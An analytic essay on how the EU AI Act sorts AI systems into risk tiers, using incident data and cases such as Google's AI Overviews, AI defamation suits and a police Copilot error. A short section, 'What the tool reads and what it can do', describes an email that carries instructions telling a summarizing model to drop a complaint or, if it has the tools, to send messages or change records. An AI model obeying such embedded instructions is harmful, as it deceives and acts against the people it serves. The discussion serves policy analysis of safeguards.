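Most recorded AI incidents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk tier, where they should cluster if the high-risk list identifies the dangerous uses. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, which classifies the incidents in the AI Incident Database, puts 5 percent of them in the prohibited tier and 26 percent in the high-risk tier, leaving about 69 percent outside both.

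A language model classifies the incidents. In the original method, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), Claude Sonnet summarized the reports of each incident and labeled the risks. In a second request, it rated the severity of the harm from the structured output of the first, so any mistake in the summary could affect the rating. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents.

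The tier shares are also unstable. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, put 3 percent of incidents in the prohibited tier and 35 percent in the high-risk tier. Its figures imply about 1,200 incidents, of which about 425 were high-risk. By June 2026 the data held 1,498 incidents, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Even if none of the added incidents had been high-risk, the high-risk share would have fallen only to about 28 percent, so the classifier has probably changed.

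Risk tiers are hard to assign. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents and had experts review the labels of 2,285. The five models they tested matched the experts' AI Act tier in only 50 to 54 percent of test cases. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports much better agreement for its own tool, about as good as that between two experts. But both projects classify a system after reading about the harm, and a provider has to classify it before any harm has happened. Hindsight may lead the projects to put some systems in a higher tier than a provider would.

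The 69 percent should also be compared with the share of all AI uses that fall outside the high-risk tier, which is most of them. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) classifies almost 3 in 10 of its 641 use cases as high-risk and about 1 in 10 as unclear. High-risk uses thus make up about the same share of the incidents as of the use cases, which would suggest that the tier doesn't predict incidents at all.

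That comparison is very rough, because the institute counts each use case once, however many people are exposed to it, and the incident records include frauds that no company would list as a use case. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the reported incidents. If none of those incidents involved high-risk uses, such uses would account for 52 percent of the other half, well above their share of use cases. The records therefore can't show whether the tier predicts harm fairly well or not at all.

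Reporting bias makes incident data even less reliable, particularly for summaries. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents and found that outsiders, such as journalists, users and regulators, discovered 95 percent of them. The organizations' own monitoring discovered only 24. Mumtaz et al. acknowledge that problems an organization finds and fixes quietly rarely enter the database.

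A deepfake of a politician is visible to anyone who watches it, but an omission from a case file summary is rarely visible outside the organization that made it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats incident databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. For omissions from summaries, that lower bound could be a tiny fraction of the true number.

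### Google's AI Overviews

Individual cases can at least show how a summary outside the high-risk tier does harm. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (The Guardian, 2026) reported in January that one had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous". Another gave false information about liver function tests. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported later that month that Google had removed some of the summaries.

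Google disputed the findings. According to Search Engine Journal, the company said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the summaries it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with that of features such as featured snippets, which quote a passage from a web page.

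Both sides could be right. The Guardian showed that dangerous errors happen but not how often, and even if the vast majority of answers are correct, a product of this size can still give many wrong ones. The comparison with snippets also leaves out that a snippet quotes one site, which a reader can decide whether to trust, while an AI Overview may combine several sites in new words.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classes the case as an incident in its incident monitor entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). According to the entry's description, the errors could worsen patients' health, but it does not identify a patient they harmed.

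Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list general health information, so a search summary falls outside it. The EU's Digital Services Act does apply, and its Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to public health. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this law, like the AI Act, refers to the likelihood and severity of risks. But its strictest duties depend on reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they apply to Google even though the feature only summarizes. The law sets no maximum error rate for health answers, and it doesn't protect readers in Britain.

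### Defamation

Defamation law has gone further than the AI Act in treating a summary as its provider's own statement. In 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that linked companies to an alleged fraud. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court found that Google had done more than display links, because the overview combined material from several sources, arranged it in a way that no single source did, and presented an independent answer.

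Security Management reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and that Google plans to appeal. If the court's reasoning is upheld, a company that summarizes other people's pages could be responsible for any false claims its summaries add. This nearly reverses the argument that a summary is low risk because it only repeats a source.

Customers of the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric cancelled their contracts after they read in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No government had sued the company, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Wolf River is suing Google. In July 2026, another US court refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*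 (2026) reports. The ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't establish liability.

Liability for defamation depends on what a statement does to someone's reputation, so a low risk tier doesn't protect a provider from it. But the victim has to discover the statement and be able to pay for a lawsuit. Wolf River found out because customers explained why they were leaving. An asylum applicant who never sees the summary of her interview has no such warning, and defamation law doesn't cover a patient who follows bad dietary advice, because the advice didn't damage her reputation.

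### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham agreed to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supplied intelligence that described trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI. He later apologized to MPs and said the error came from Microsoft's Copilot, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

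OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) describes the false information as leading to the ban. That AI-generated description probably overstates Copilot's part. The match was one of several examples the police cited. The inspector of constabulary also found that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. Officers who already favoured a ban had less reason to check a match that supported it.

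The assistant failed at finding information, not at shortening a supplied document, although staff might use the same assistant for both. Even in the EU, a general office assistant used for background research on a match would probably fall outside Annex III's entries on law enforcement. The remedies came from elsewhere, after the match. A parliamentary committee questioned the chief constable, the Home Secretary ordered an inspection, and, according to the OECD's entry, the force suspended the tool.

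### What the tool reads and what it can do

A task label also leaves out where a tool's text comes from. Anyone can email an inbox that an AI tool summarizes, and the email may instruct the model to, for example, leave out another sender's complaint. If the tool can only write summaries, the result is a bad summary, but if it can also send messages or change records, an email like this might cause it to do so. Both tools summarize email, but the second needs much stricter limits.

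### The case for fixed tiers

The main advantage of fixed tiers is that everyone knows the rules in advance. A company can find out what duties a product will carry before spending money on it, and two councils that buy the same tool for the same purpose should reach the same answer. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), supporters expect clearer routes to compliance and more consistent enforcement. But the paper also cites an early appliedAI Institute study of more than 100 AI systems, in which it was unclear which tier 40 percent of them belonged to. In the institute's later list of 641 use cases, the tier was unclear for only about 10 percent, though the two samples may not be comparable.

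Sorting tools by category also saves time. If testing one tool by hand takes 100 hours, an organization with 50 AI tools would need 5,000 hours to test them all, or about a year's work for three full-time employees. Most of that time would go into tools that couldn't do much harm. A quick sort by type of use lets the organization spend its testing hours on the few that could.

Fixed categories also leave officials less discretion. A ministry that can rate the risk of its own summarizer case by case has an obvious reason to rate it low. Measuring the risk doesn't solve this if the ministry also chooses the sample and the severity scale.

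Regulators would struggle to do the measuring instead. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) noted that EU countries were still choosing the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. A new authority with a small staff can check whether a product's advertising matches an entry on a list, but it can't retest thousands of products whenever vendors change the models.

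The AI Act's defenders can add that it doesn't classify systems by task alone. It first considers the area and purpose of use, which are close to what the hypothetical table calls the setting, and the setting explained most of the harm in that table. The Commission also wants providers to read the exemptions narrowly. The evidence on summaries therefore counts mostly against lists like San Francisco's, which classify by task. For the AI Act, the problem is mainly the filter, where the task again becomes decisive and a "neutral" asylum summary can leave the high-risk tier.

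Legislators also accepted some risk on purpose. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the lowest tier as a judgement that the burden of regulating those systems would outweigh the benefits. On that view, an occasional harm from a low-tier summarizer doesn't prove that the tier is wrong. Critics would have to show that the harm is large enough to justify the burden on all the harmless tools that would move to a higher tier along with the summarizer.

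The Commission has to review the list in Annex III every year, and can add a use if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. For the first review, it consulted EU countries and analysed incident databases. Many countries saw no need for changes, and they generally considered it premature to amend a list whose rules did not yet apply.

Under this power, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so it could add a kind of asylum tool but not general health summaries in a search engine. It doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028, and adding an area would take new legislation.

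### The critics' case

Legal scholars object that the AI Act is less risk-based than intended. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers calls for applying the Act according to its original, risk-based intention. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Ebers argues that the risk categories are predefined and inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

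The power to amend the list partly answers the complaint about inflexibility. The complaint about self-certification is harder to answer for summarizers, because information left out of a summary seldom gives regulators reason to investigate.

Novelli and colleagues object that the Act sorts systems by broad area of application and has no clear method for assessing their risks in concrete situations. Gasiola and colleagues find no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the impact assessment to the recent guidelines. A defender could reply that the legislators assessed the risks once, for whole categories, so that providers wouldn't have to. But the filter was meant for systems that pose no significant risk, and a provider can use it without measuring its system's risk.

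A more radical criticism is that nobody can list the harms in advance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based rules assume that causes are stable and that regulation won't change how the system behaves. It's plausible that summaries break this second assumption. If a high accuracy rating leads caseworkers to check summaries less, the rating has changed the risk it was supposed to describe. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a tool after launch, but a weaker reason to abandon tiers, because a company still needs to know its duties when it starts selling.

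In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that risk-based policies reproduce existing inequalities through the way they construct and calculate risk. For summarizers, that could happen if a low average error rate hid much worse results for applicants who need an interpreter.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) proposes adding high-risk sectors and moving towards more sector-specific rules. This would suit medical summaries, where a health regulator already knows the harm a wrong dose can cause. It would help less with general assistants, which people use in every sector.

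### Four other ways to set a tier

A regulator could set tiers by consequence, measured performance or the number of people reached, or could start each use in a low tier and revise the tier after incidents. The table applies these schemes to four uses.

| Tier set by | Parking committee minutes | Asylum interview summaries | Search summaries about health | Police research on a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
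| Task alone | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Consequence | Low | High | High | High |
| Measured performance | Depends on the error rate | Depends on the error rate | Depends on the questions tested | Depends on the questions tested |
| People reached | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Revision after incidents | Low | Low until an error becomes known | Higher after the Guardian's investigation | Higher after the false match |

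**Tiering by consequence** gives the most sensible answers in the table, but someone has to foresee the consequences. An office assistant can be used to help decide who may attend a football match, even though nobody installs it for that purpose. The same search summarizer answers questions about cancer diets and cinema times, so its tier would have to depend on the question. The US federal test is one version of this scheme, based on whether AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision. An agency could get around it by calling the summary background reading and having staff tick a box to confirm that they considered all the evidence.

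**Tiering by measured performance** is the only one of the four schemes that directly rewards a provider for making fewer errors. A regulator might put a summarizer in a low tier if an independent test found serious errors in fewer than 2 percent of its summaries. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes statistical certification of AI systems and notes that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

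*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues against relying on test scores because good performance on a test may not carry over to new cases. It proposes two tiers based on where people use a system: a high-risk tier where human intervention is crucial, and a low-risk tier left to users, with suitable disclaimers. Vectara's results support the objection to test scores, since the hallucination rates it measured rose sharply when it switched to longer and harder articles. Testing on an office's own documents reduces the problem, but those documents can also change.

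A measured tier might also rate the parking minutes as riskier than the asylum summaries, if the minutes contained more errors and the test ignored severity. Providers could game the test by submitting short, simple documents or by making summaries vague. "The inspector raised several points" is almost impossible to get wrong, but it is useless to anyone deciding which care home to visit.

Regulators could set risk tiers by the number of people a product reaches, as the Digital Services Act already does for platforms and search engines. Reach is easy to count, and it identifies products in which a rare error will happen often. But it would put Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, with 1,200 cases a month, far below a search engine, although one of its summaries could affect whether someone may work with children. A vendor could also stay under the threshold by selling the same summarizer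 to forty councils as forty separate products, unless the regulator counted them together.

Starting a task in a low tier and raising it after incidents avoids burdening tools that turn out to be safe. But someone has to be harmed first, and the organization or the victim has to notice. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the duty to report them falls on providers of high-risk systems. If a summarizer leaves the high-risk tier through the filter, its provider therefore doesn't have to file the reports that might show it belonged there.

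This scheme is the easiest to game, because an organization that never checked for failures would have none to report and would keep its low tier. The Home Office knows about its unfit asylum summaries only because specialists check a sample.
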